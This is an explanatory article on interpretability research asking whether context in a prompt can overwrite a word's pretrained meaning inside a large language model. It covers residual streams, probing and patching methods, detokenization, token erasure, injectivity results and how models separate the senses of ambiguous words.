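# Can context overwrite a word's meaning inside a large language model?

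## What is a word's meaning inside a language model, and what would count as overwriting it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The network computes with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Training gives each entry in the model's vocabulary a starting vector that reflects how people have used the word across a very large body of writing. This vector and the rest of the model's weights determine the word's pretrained meaning, which is what the word stands for by default. The weights stay fixed after training.

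A text can still use a familiar word in an unfamiliar way. *ICLR* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how context reorganises a model's vectors, gives the example of a prompt about a new product called strawberry. Within that prompt, the word has a context meaning as well as its usual one. The model has to process the prompt in a forward pass, a single run of the text through all the layers with no change to the weights, so the context meaning has to be represented somewhere in the vectors that the pass produces. It might replace the fruit meaning, exist alongside it, or remain in the vectors for the words that introduced the product until a later step uses it.

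### From token to word vector

Take the prompt "In this story strawberry is a company that makes phones. On Monday strawberry opened a shop", and follow the second "strawberry".

The model first cuts the text into tokens, the units it reads, each of them a word or a piece of one. Every token has a row in a table called the embedding matrix, and the model copies that row out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for inspecting and adjusting language models, write the starting vector at position i as

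x_i (before the first layer) = W_E[t_i] + p_i

where W_E is the embedding matrix, t_i the token and p_i a vector that marks the position. Recent models typically leave p_i out and bring position in later, during attention. In those models "strawberry" starts from exactly the same numbers in a recipe and in a stock-market report. It also starts from them at every new occurrence, including the occurrences that follow a redefinition.

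The layers come next (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions, using many heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at every position it can read. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It then uses the weights to blend other vectors, called values, from the same positions, and writes the blend to the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that separate matrices determine where a head reads from and what it copies. In the example, a head might match the second "strawberry" with the first one, or with "company", and copy information from there.

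The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Researchers often describe it as a kind of memory in which the first matrix detects patterns in the vector and the second writes associated content back.

In decoder models, the type behind nearly all current chatbots, each position can attend to itself and to earlier positions, but never to later ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model adds minus infinity to the score of every later position, which forces its weight to zero. The keys and values of past tokens therefore never change, and software can store them and reuse them as the text grows. A word vector, the vector at the word's own position after a given layer, depends on the word and on what came before it. A definition can therefore change the vector for an occurrence of the word only if it comes before that occurrence.

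The same rule affects measurement. If the tokenizer splits "strawberry" into pieces, only the last piece can draw on the whole word. That makes it the natural readout position, the position whose vector a study measures.

Both blocks write by adding. If x is the vector going into a layer, the vector coming out is

x_new = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x + attention(x))

leaving aside a rescaling step that each block applies to its input. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have written so far. After the last layer the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. The vector at "strawberry" can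 thus affect the output by two routes. It shapes the prediction of the token directly after it, and later positions read from it through attention.

### Adding a meaning and cancelling one

Researchers usually work from the linear representation hypothesis to explain how a vector with thousands of entries carries meaning. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) states it as the idea that networks represent concepts as linear features. Under this hypothesis, some direction in the vector space corresponds to "is a fruit", and the further a word vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the fruit property is present. A model can hold more such directions than its vectors have entries, because nearly perpendicular directions interfere only a little. Researchers call this superposition. The hypothesis has exceptions. Park and colleagues cite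 work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which no single direction captures.

Suppose there are only two directions, with the first number measuring "fruit" and the second "company", and "strawberry" starts at (3, 0). The table lists some things the layers could write at the word's position, depending on the preceding text.

| Written by the layers | Resulting word vector | Fruit remaining | Cosine with (3, 0) |
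|---|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.00 |
| (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.60 |
| (0, 12) | (3, 12) | 3 | 0.24 |
| (−3, 4) | (0, 4) | 0 | 0.00 |

The vector (3, 4) is a case of *addition*, in which the layers have written the context meaning into the word vector and left the pretrained meaning at full strength. In (0, 4), the layers have also written −3 along the fruit direction, which cancels what the embedding supplied. *Replacement* in the strict sense requires this cancellation, so that the pretrained meaning can no longer be read from the word vector and no longer drives the output. The row with nothing written is compatible with *later lookup*, in which the context meaning stays at other positions, such as those of the defining sentence, and the model retrieves it only when it has to use the word.

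The vector (3, 12) still contains the whole fruit component, even though its cosine with the starting vector is only 0.24. But the rescaling step means that a block reads the vector at a standard length, so the fruit signal it receives is about a quarter of what (3, 0) would have given. A large enough addition can therefore greatly weaken the signal from an old meaning without removing it.

Although each layer only adds to the residual stream, it can in principle erase information there by adding the negative of what is already present. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes each layer as adding to the stream "rather than completely overwriting it", which is correct about the operation but doesn't settle whether earlier information survives. According to Elhage and colleagues, information persists unless another layer actively deletes it. They also reported hints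 that some components do delete information, perhaps to free up room.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found attention heads in a four-layer model that erase an earlier head's output. They measured how much of a vector b survives in a vector a with the projection ratio, a·b / |b|², which for b = (3, 0) gives 1 at a = (3, 4) and 0 at a = (0, 4). The ratio for one first-layer head's output stayed at about 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight heads wrote against it and together removed about 90 per cent. When the researchers hid that output from what the six heads copy, most of the erasing stopped, and 0.91 of the output survived the third layer's attention block, against 0.12 in a normal run. So a transformer can read something and write its negative, but the study doesn't show whether one does this to a word's meaning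 because a text has redefined the word. It examined the erasure of one head's output in one small model, and that head's apparent contribution to the model's output hardly varied with the input text.

In larger models, partial cancellation is routine. Patrawala and colleagues found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly cancel what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two layers' outputs. They suggested that layers add candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, which could include a word meaning that doesn't fit the context. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) instead attributes the cancellation to the gated feed-forward blocks that most current models use. In these blocks, a neuron whose gate is closed still lets through a small negative multiple of its input, and the sum of these leaks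 shrinks whatever the block reads. Across ten models, this reduced the average direction's size by 15 to 46 per cent, though a fifth to a third of individual directions grew. The effect was not specific to the previous layer's contribution. The cancellation disappeared when Dam and Gopalakrishnan retrained a small Qwen model while gradually removing the leak, but remained after identical retraining with the leak left in.

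This account looks better supported, because it rests on an intervention that removes the effect. It implies that a word's fruit component may shrink from one layer to the next in any text. So shrinkage is a sign of replacement only if the component shrinks more than it does for the same word, at the same layer, in a comparable text without the redefinition.

### The measuring tools

Researchers have to find axes such as "fruit" and "company" in a real model because they aren't labelled. The most common method is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the model's vectors while the model stays frozen. Someone might train one on the vectors of many fruit words and non-fruit words, then apply it to "strawberry" after a redefinition. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but Zhang and colleagues stress that this doesn't show the model uses it. A failure is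 also inconclusive, since the information may be there in a form that a simple classifier misses.

A probe can recover a quantity from a model's vector even when the model does not use the quantity from that vector. Darade and Thorat (2026) showed this in *Represented Is Not Computed*, where they trained ten-layer transformers to report one digit of a number N written in base B, at digit position D. (For 255 in base 16, positions 0 and 1 both give 15.) The textbook formula divides N by B to the power D, rounds down and takes the remainder modulo B. A probe on the vector at D's position recovered the quotient almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.96 where 1 is perfect. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions received from D's position with what they received in another prompt. If the other prompt differed only in N, or only in B, no answer changed. If it differed only in D, the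 answer switched to the other prompt's in 99.84 per cent of cases. The quotient depends on all three numbers, so the answer positions were not taking it from D's position. These were small models trained on a single task. Some of the quantities were nearly as decodable before training as after it, so a probe's success alone does not show that a model has learned to compute a quantity.

Other tools compare vectors with one another. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their length. Besides the weakness shown in the toy table, it has a practical one: a few entries that are large at every token can dominate the result. Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the five largest entries to zero and subtracted each layer's average before comparing vectors. For two of their models, the subtraction alone determined the cosine's sign. Principal component analysis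 finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most, usually so that a researcher can plot the first two. Structure that doesn't appear in such a plot may lie in the third and fourth components.

Other tools turn vectors back into words. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from a middle layer, as if the model stopped there, and lists the tokens that score highest. It assumes that middle layers encode things the way the last layer does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that for two small models, BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, the logit lens mostly returns the input token at many layers. A researcher studying overwriting could easily mistake this for a sign that the word's pretrained meaning had survived. *MicroLens* (2026) describes two refinements: the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, and the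 J-lens, which uses the average effect that a small change at a given layer has on the last layer.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) goes further by using the model to describe a vector in words. The method copies a vector from one prompt, puts it in place of a placeholder in another, such as the X in "Tell me facts about X", and lets the model continue. Only the vector carries information over from the original prompt, so the method is well suited to testing what a redefined word's vector contains by itself. However, the remaining layers can add knowledge, so the description may contain more than the vector did. The logit lens is the special case in which the vector goes straight to the last layer.

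Finding out what the model uses requires intervening in its computation. Activation patching copies a vector from one run into another, at a chosen layer and position, and measures how the output changes. Ablation removes a component, by setting it to zero or to its average, and measures the effect. Both give much stronger evidence than a probe, but they are slow because each test needs its own forward pass. Ablation can also push a model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

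A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that looks for directions without using labels. It learns to rebuild the model's vectors from a large dictionary of features, typically 16 to 128 times as many as the vector has entries, with a penalty for using many at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. The reconstructions are imperfect, so a feature that seems to disappear after a word is redefined may have been lost in the reconstruction.

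### Telling the outcomes apart

If the model completes "What strawberry sells is" with "phones" after the phone-company prompt, its answer has changed, but we would expect that change under all three outcomes. The model could even have copied "phones" from the first sentence without treating "strawberry" as a company. An unchanged answer is no more decisive, because a word vector can change without affecting the answer to a particular question.

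A cleaner test uses two prompts that end with the same sentences. One opens by redefining "strawberry", and the other opens with neutral text of the same length. Researchers can then probe the later "strawberry" in both prompts and swap vectors between them.

Under replacement, a fruit probe that works in the neutral run fails in the redefined run, while a company probe succeeds. Copying the redefined word vector into the neutral run makes the model talk about phones, and questions about taste or colour don't bring the fruit meaning back. However, later positions read from "strawberry" at every layer, including early layers before any cancelling has happened. In Darade and Thorat's models, these early reads mattered most. A fruit component that is gone by layer 20 could already have affected later positions through layer 5, so showing replacement requires patching across the whole depth of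 the model.

If context adds the new meaning without removing the old one, both probes succeed on the same vector. Copying that vector into the neutral run again brings in the company meaning, but it also brings in the fruit meaning, which should become detectable once the company direction is subtracted. The old meaning may also be readable but have no effect on what the model writes next. By the definitions above, this is still addition, though it looks like replacement if we examine only the model's output.

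If the model looks up the new definition later, the word's vector still encodes the fruit meaning, and patching that vector from one run into the other doesn't change the answers. Patching the positions of the defining sentence does change them, as does blocking later positions from attending to that sentence.

The company probe needs its own control. Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream at one position often holds information about other tokens, so a company signal at "strawberry" may mean only that a company is mentioned nearby. A third prompt, which mentions a phone company but does not call it strawberry, would show how much of the signal comes from the topic alone. The outcomes can also be mixed, since a model could cancel half of the fruit component, giving (1.5, 4), and also use the definition later.

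### Which "meaning"?

So far we have treated a meaning as a quantity along a direction. Park and colleagues instead start from conceptual role semantics, which they trace to the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Ned Block. On this theory, a word's meaning comes from the inferences and connections that link it to other words. "Strawberry" means what it does because one can infer "fruit", "red" and "edible" from it. Park and colleagues therefore give familiar words new neighbours and check whether the whole set of vectors rearranges.

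What counts as overwriting depends on the theory of meaning. If a word's meaning is its role, a leftover fruit component that the model never uses is not part of what "strawberry" means in that text, and overwriting would show up as a change in how the word relates to others. On the view that meaning is stored content, the old meaning is still there. Requiring the pretrained meaning both to be unreadable and to have no effect is strict, but either side could accept the result.

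Philosophers of language disagree about a related question, whether words bring a fixed meaning to each sentence. Contextualists hold that context can shift what any expression contributes. Semantic minimalists defend a stable literal meaning underneath, and eliminativists deny that words have stored meanings. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, asks which of these positions the transformer fits, assuming that such models interpret what they read. Grindrod's answer is a mixture. The transformer is contextualist in that attention is practically certain to alter the representation of every word, even words that don't call for context as "I" or "here" does. But attention starts from a token embedding that is the same on every occasion, and Grindrod treats this embedding as a standing meaning.

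Grindrod points out that embeddings are the same kind of object as the vectors the layers output, and that they already group words sensibly. Both points answer the obvious objection that embeddings are only raw material, with too little content to be meanings. In BERT, an older model whose attention runs in both directions, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "horses", "dog" and "cattle". Those of "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk", so one standing meaning seems to cover both geology and music. This is decent evidence against eliminativism, at least for anyone who accepts that vectors can represent meaning.

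Grindrod leaves open whether attention removes, adds or modifies the information in a word's embedding. The residual sum suggests that removal is not the normal case, because the embedding stays in the total unless some block adds its negative. The next occurrence of the word also starts from the full embedding. The paper's informal description makes removal sound normal, since it has each round of attention replace a word's embedding with a new one.

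## How is a word's meaning built up from layer to layer?

A word's vector changes a lot between the first layer and the last, even in text that uses the word in its usual sense. Roughly, early layers join the pieces of a word, middle layers add facts and associations, and late layers turn the vector into a prediction of the next token. Some of these ordinary changes look like the loss of a meaning, so researchers have to account for them before attributing a change to a redefinition.

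### Joining the pieces of a word

A tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which mean little separately. The model then joins such pieces, a process researchers call detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had cut into "Libert" and "arian".

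In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that four open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters join a word's tokens into a single representation. Their most detailed results are for Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They took 10,000 English words of two or more tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, keeping final tokens at the end. They then used a simple classifier to tell words from nonwords from the vector at the last token alone. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers, rose quickly from layer 2 to layer 6 and reached 89 per cent at layer 13. At the second-to-last token, accuracy reached only 61 per cent, so the signal depends on the complete word.

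To find out which word the vector at a split word's last piece stands for, Kaplan and colleagues split words that normally form one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". The intact word has its own row in the embedding matrix, and at layer 15 the last piece's vector was closer to this row than to any other in more than 80 per cent of cases. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no such row, so for these the researchers used Patchscopes, inserting the last piece's vector into a prompt to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the whole word 64 per cent of the time. It failed on 22.6 per cent of the words whichever layer the vector came from. Some of these failures may be due to the method, which feeds a middle-layer vector in at the bottom of the network.

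Attention and feed-forward blocks both help join the pieces of a split word. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the earlier ones, and afterwards it attends to them only weakly. Feed-forward blocks then write something close to the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues cancelled just those outputs, in about 5 per cent of layers, the share of split words they could recover fell from 85 to 18 per cent. Cancelling the same number of random outputs made almost no difference. Given country names split in two, the model named the right capital 88 per cent of the time with no cancellations, 74 per cent after random ones and 41 per cent after the targeted ones. Kaplan and colleagues infer that the feed-forward blocks hold an inner lexicon from which the model retrieves whole words.

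Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to study how a model combines the pieces of a split word. In Llama 2 7B, "po" and "or" together give a vector close to that of the intact word "poor", whereas "err" and "or" give a bad match for "error". Both words end in the same piece, so the difference must reach the last position through attention. Across thousands of such pairs, copying the second layer's attention output from the successful run into the failed one closed 53 per cent of the gap to the successful word's vector. For pairs that share the first piece and differ in the last, copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53 per cent of the gap. Attention seems to pass along some information about the earlier piece, which the feed-forward block then seems to combine with the last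 one.

When Busigin and Pinter scaled the feed-forward output up or down, the match changed smoothly, with no threshold. They take this as evidence against the idea that the block looks up discrete entries. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, since Kaplan and colleagues describe a soft lexicon that combines several vectors.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested. The steps took one to five layers in models with rotary position encodings, which give attention heads access to the relative distances between tokens, and five to ten in models that learn a vector for each absolute position. The study covers only words that also exist as single tokens, so words the tokenizer normally splits may behave differently. Joining can also fail. After "advance" and "d", Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "raft", as if the "d" had begun a new word. Measurements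 of a redefined word at a very early layer, or after a failed join, may therefore reflect only a fragment of the word.

### Adding facts to a name

Geva, Bastings and colleagues gave the standard account of what happens next in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). They studied the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They applied the logit lens to the vector at the last token of the name in each prompt and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Then they counted how many of these, leaving out common words, appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the thing named.

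The share of high-scoring words associated with the name rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. It was only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J for the average of the name's token embeddings. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the vector for "Iron Man" gave high scores to words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Geva and colleagues then set the outputs of ten consecutive feed-forward or attention blocks to zero at the name's last token. Removing early feed-forward outputs cut the share by about 88 per cent, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 per cent. So most of the added associations come from what the feed-forward weights learned in training, and the name triggers them.

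The name's vector contains far more than the sentence needs, and attention later selects the relevant fact from it. Blocking the final position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. In 68.2 per cent of prompts, the answer was the top-scoring token in at least one attention block's output at the final position, but it ranked about 1,000th on average in the name's own vector at the same layer.

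Geva and colleagues acknowledge that the vocabulary scores are only approximate in middle layers, but the blocking experiments don't depend on those scores. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward blocks are important in GPT-type models, but reports that Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

This stage could work against a redefinition. If the vector for "strawberry" still represents the fruit when it reaches the blocks that add associations, those blocks may add "red" and "sweet" to it, despite the opening sentence about phones.

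### Turning towards the next word

By its final layer, a decoder has a prediction of the next token at every position. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes how eleven models form this prediction. From about the midpoint of the model, the feed-forward blocks contain more and more neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens. Neurons that lower scores then outnumber them, and the neurons that raise scores become rarer after about 90 per cent of the depth.

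Kaplan and colleagues had less success recovering split words after layer 15, possibly because of this shift toward the next token. In "strawberry opened a shop", the last layers at "strawberry" have to predict "opened" or something like it. If the fruit signal fades in those layers, that isn't evidence that context has replaced the fruit meaning.

For this reason, the last layer is often a poor place to look for meaning. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks and found that intermediate layers often give better features than the last. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. On most kinds of task, performance rose at first, dipped around 40 to 60 per cent of the way through the layers, then recovered. It usually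 peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. The two studies disagree about the middle layers, but both score whole texts, so neither shows which layer best represents a single word.

### What becomes of the original token?

If a vector comes to stand for a whole word or name, it might stop encoding the token it started from. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B (*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, 2024). For every layer, they trained separate linear probes to identify the current token, each of the three before it and the next one. They then applied the probes to names in factual prompts, including 5,063 prompts that Llama 2 completed correctly.

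At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes quickly lost the ability to identify "Wars" or the preceding "Star" over successive layers. This loss was much weaker at other positions, but it also appeared at the ends of ordinary words that the tokenizer splits. One-token names kept information about the preceding token almost perfectly, so being a name isn't enough to cause the loss. Feucht and colleagues interpret the loss as a trace of the model combining several tokens into one unit.

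They also turned the effect into a score and used it to search Wikipedia text for such units. Of the sequences that scored well enough and recurred, 44.9 per cent were split words or names in Llama 2, compared with 5 per cent in Llama 3. In both models, the method missed nearly all the words and names it should have found. The loss at the ends of names is clear, but it doesn't reliably show which tokens a model has fused.

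"Star Wars" is an ordinary case that resembles overwriting. "Star" leads the model to give "Wars" a meaning it doesn't have alone, and the original token becomes harder to read. However, the model learned "Star Wars" in training and has weights that respond to it. It has no such weights for a phone company called strawberry.

A token's identity may still be present in layers where probes have trouble detecting it. Rizwan and colleagues trained token-identity probes on ordinary Wikipedia text and found that accuracy was high in early layers, lowest around mid-depth, partly restored later, and lower again near the end. In a decoder, a position can't receive information from later positions, and earlier positions don't contain information about its token unless the text repeats the token or makes it predictable. The partial recovery therefore suggests that much of the information passed through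 the middle layers in a form that the probes detected poorly.

### Recoverable in principle, unreadable in practice

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a much stronger result about what survives. A map is injective if different inputs never give the same output. They showed that a decoder model is almost certainly injective from prompts to the vector at the last token. For two different prompts s and s′, consider the squared distance between their vectors r as a function of the model's weights θ:

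h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide, meaning they give the same vector, wherever h is zero. The proof assumes that every operation in the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, which makes h real-analytic too. This means h is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve drawn on a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. If the prompts differ at an early token, for example, one head can attend almost entirely to that token and copy it to the last position. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore avoid collisions with probability one. Gradient descent can't map a region of weights with positive volume into the set that causes collisions, so the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite amount of training.

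Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions, which is consistent with the proof. They counted two vectors as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They also built an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers a prompt from the vectors at all its positions in one layer. It tries tokens at the first position until the model reproduces the observed vector, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, taking 28 seconds on average. They leave efficient recovery from only the last position's vector to future work.

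The proof ignores the rounding that real computers do. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or with vectors rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. The vectors of the hardest prompts to separate also moved closer together as contexts grew longer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes having a unique vector for each possible input from having a practical way to invert the model.

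This is compatible with token erasure because injectivity only requires the vectors to differ, by any amount and in any way. If we cut the phone-company prompt off at the second "strawberry" and write another version with "blueberry" in both places, the two final vectors must differ, but a difference of 0.001 in one entry would be enough, and a probe trained on varied text could easily miss it. The difference might also encode only the company's name and nothing about fruit, so the proof doesn't guarantee that any of the word's pretrained meaning survives.

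Replacement requires that the old meaning "can no longer be read" from the vectors, and a useful test of this has to limit the reader to something like a simple probe. SipIt can recover the word "strawberry" from the vectors, and anyone who knows English can then supply the fruit meaning. If that counted as reading the meaning, replacement would be practically impossible by definition. A simple probe can miss information that is present, but attention and feed-forward blocks also begin by multiplying the vector by a matrix, much as a linear probe does. Information that the probe can't find is therefore likely to be harder for the next layer to use, although several layers together might still decode it.

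Comparing raw vectors can miss information that is easy to read once the vectors are multiplied by the right matrix. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested Llama 2 7B on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. With raw vectors, the nearest neighbour was correct 47 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 80 per cent when they multiplied the vectors by a matrix built from the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. A matrix built from heads that copy literal tokens worked better for changes of form, such as "code" to "coding". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) shows that when the model is about to copy a word of several tokens, the meaning-copying heads attend to the word's last token, while the token-copying heads attend to whichever token comes next. A word's spelling and meaning can therefore be present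 in the same vector and reach the output by separate routes.

### How far context moves the vector

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured how much a word's vector varies from one sentence to another in ELMo, BERT and the smallest GPT-2, all now long out of date. For each word that appears in at least five different contexts, Ethayarajh computed self-similarity at every layer, which is the average cosine between the word's vectors over all pairs of occurrences. A value of 1 means that context does not change the vector's direction.

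Self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, and in the last layer of GPT-2 a word's vectors were hardly more alike than those of random words. The vectors of words such as "the" and "of" varied most, although these words have few distinct senses, which means that much of the variation must come from something other than a choice between senses. Ethayarajh also found that a single fixed direction explained, on average, less than 5 per cent of the variance in a word's vectors, after subtracting what a single direction explains for random words.

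Context could produce the same low figures by adding a large component to a word's vector, without replacing any of it, as with the toy vector (3, 12). Suppose every occurrence of "strawberry" keeps a fruit component of 3, and each context adds a component of 12 in its own separate direction. The cosine between any two occurrences is then 9/153, or about 0.06. With many occurrences, the best single direction explains about 6 per cent of their total squared length. Both figures are close to zero even though every occurrence keeps the whole fruit component.

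Ethayarajh's subtractions correct for anisotropy, the tendency of a model's vectors to cluster in a narrow cone. In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. If random words average 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's own occurrences are less alike than unrelated words are.

Vectors in newer models also tend to point in similar directions. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosine similarities above 0.85 at mid-depth for every model in five families, and 0.99 or more in some layers of OPT and Qwen3. In most of these families, unlike in GPT-2, the average drops sharply over the final two layers. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that this similarity may partly reflect how models encode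 syntax and may help them generalise, so it isn't purely a defect.

Whatever its cause, anisotropy can hide a change of meaning. The fruit vector (3, 0) and the phone-company vector (0, 4) have a cosine of 0. If both gain a third entry of 30 that every word in the layer shares, their cosine rises to about 0.99, so completely replacing one meaning with the other would look like almost no change. Subtracting the layer's average vector first, as Dam and Gopalakrishnan did, removes what all words share and returns the cosine here to 0. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) shows that in GPT-2 the length of this average vector grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. In the last layer, a typical token's average vector lies only about 0.3 times that length from the centre, so an uncorrected cosine there mostly measures what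 all words have in common.

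## How does context select one sense of an ambiguous word?

"Bank" is a homonym, a word with unrelated meanings (a lender or the side of a river), while "mouse" is a polyseme, a word with related meanings (an animal or a computer device). Both are everyday examples of context changing a word's vector. Unlike in the strawberry example, the model learned all the meanings in training, so the text only has to favour one of them. In sentences about computers, a model might routinely delete the animal sense of "mouse", which would be close to replacing the word's meaning. Or it might keep that sense but add so much information about computers that the animal sense has little effect.

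### How the clue reaches the word

In a decoder, attention has to bring clues from the context to the ambiguous word. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the attention heads that do this in Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They used 504 pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", along with people's ratings of how related the two uses are. They left out ambiguous verbs because the clue came after the verb, as in "broke the promise", and a decoder can't use later words when it processes the verb.

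Rivière and Trott first tested how well the cosine distance between the two "lamb" vectors predicted the human ratings. Distances from the 14-million-parameter model explained 15 per cent of the variance in the ratings, compared with 52 per cent for the 410-million-parameter model and 60 per cent for the best model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. The figure for agreement between people was 64 per cent.

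They then measured how strongly each head attends from the noun to the clue. In the smallest model, one head in layer 3 gave the clue an average weight of 0.76. Much of this weight came from the head's tendency to attend to the previous token, whatever it was. In "friendly sort of lamb", the same head attended mainly to "of", although another head in that layer still attended to "friendly". When the clue was a verb, as in "swung the bat", different heads attended to it. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that attended to the clue in all these versions.

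To test whether the heads matter, Rivière and Trott set the heads' query and key matrices to zero, so that the heads could no longer choose positions by content. In the smallest model, ablating the two layer-3 heads removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's original performance than ablating two other heads from the same layer. In the 410-million-parameter model, ablating the chosen heads had a tiny effect on average and no detectable effect at the best layer. Rivière and Trott suggest that the larger model's 384 heads overlap in what they do.

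These experiments changed only which tokens the heads attend to. The information a head passes on from those tokens depends on its value matrix, which Rivière and Trott didn't change. The results therefore identify a route by which "marinated" can affect "lamb", but they don't show whether the head adds the food sense, cancels the animal sense or does both.

### The distance between senses rises and falls

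Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through three decoders: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 32B. For each model, they used about 160 pairs of sentences with homonyms and 90 with polysemes. After every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's vectors in the two sentences.

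They also applied the logit lens to both vectors and compared the resulting predictions using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions P and Q are the same and grows as they differ:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P_i log(P_i / Q_i)

In a separate experiment, they copied the word's vector from one sentence into the other (patching) and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those for the source sentence. The table gives the results for homonyms in early, middle and late layers. The distances are averages for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models. The patching figures are for copying in one direction, and the other direction gave similar results.

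| Model | Distance between senses (early, middle, late) | Top tokens matching the source after patching (early, middle, late) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07, 0.22, 0.17 | 34%, 79%, 97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28%, 73%, 95% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23%, 66%, 95% |

In all three models, the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, but the predictions kept diverging. In GPT-2, the average KL divergence rose from 2.1 in early layers to 10.7 in the middle and 16.5 in late layers, and the larger models showed the same trend. Polysemes behaved almost exactly like homonyms. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers preserve the distinction between senses in a form that cosine distance captures poorly.

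### Where the clue stands in the sentence

Scott and colleagues give "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" as examples of their patching sentences. The two sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so in a decoder the vectors at "bank" must also be identical at every layer. Scott and colleagues describe making the patch "at the target position", which is the position of the ambiguous word, so for this pair they would have replaced a vector with a copy of itself.

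The example seems to be a mistake in the description. In the list of patching sentences, the pair for "bank" is "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", which already differ before "bank". Most of the other pairs also put a clue before the ambiguous word.

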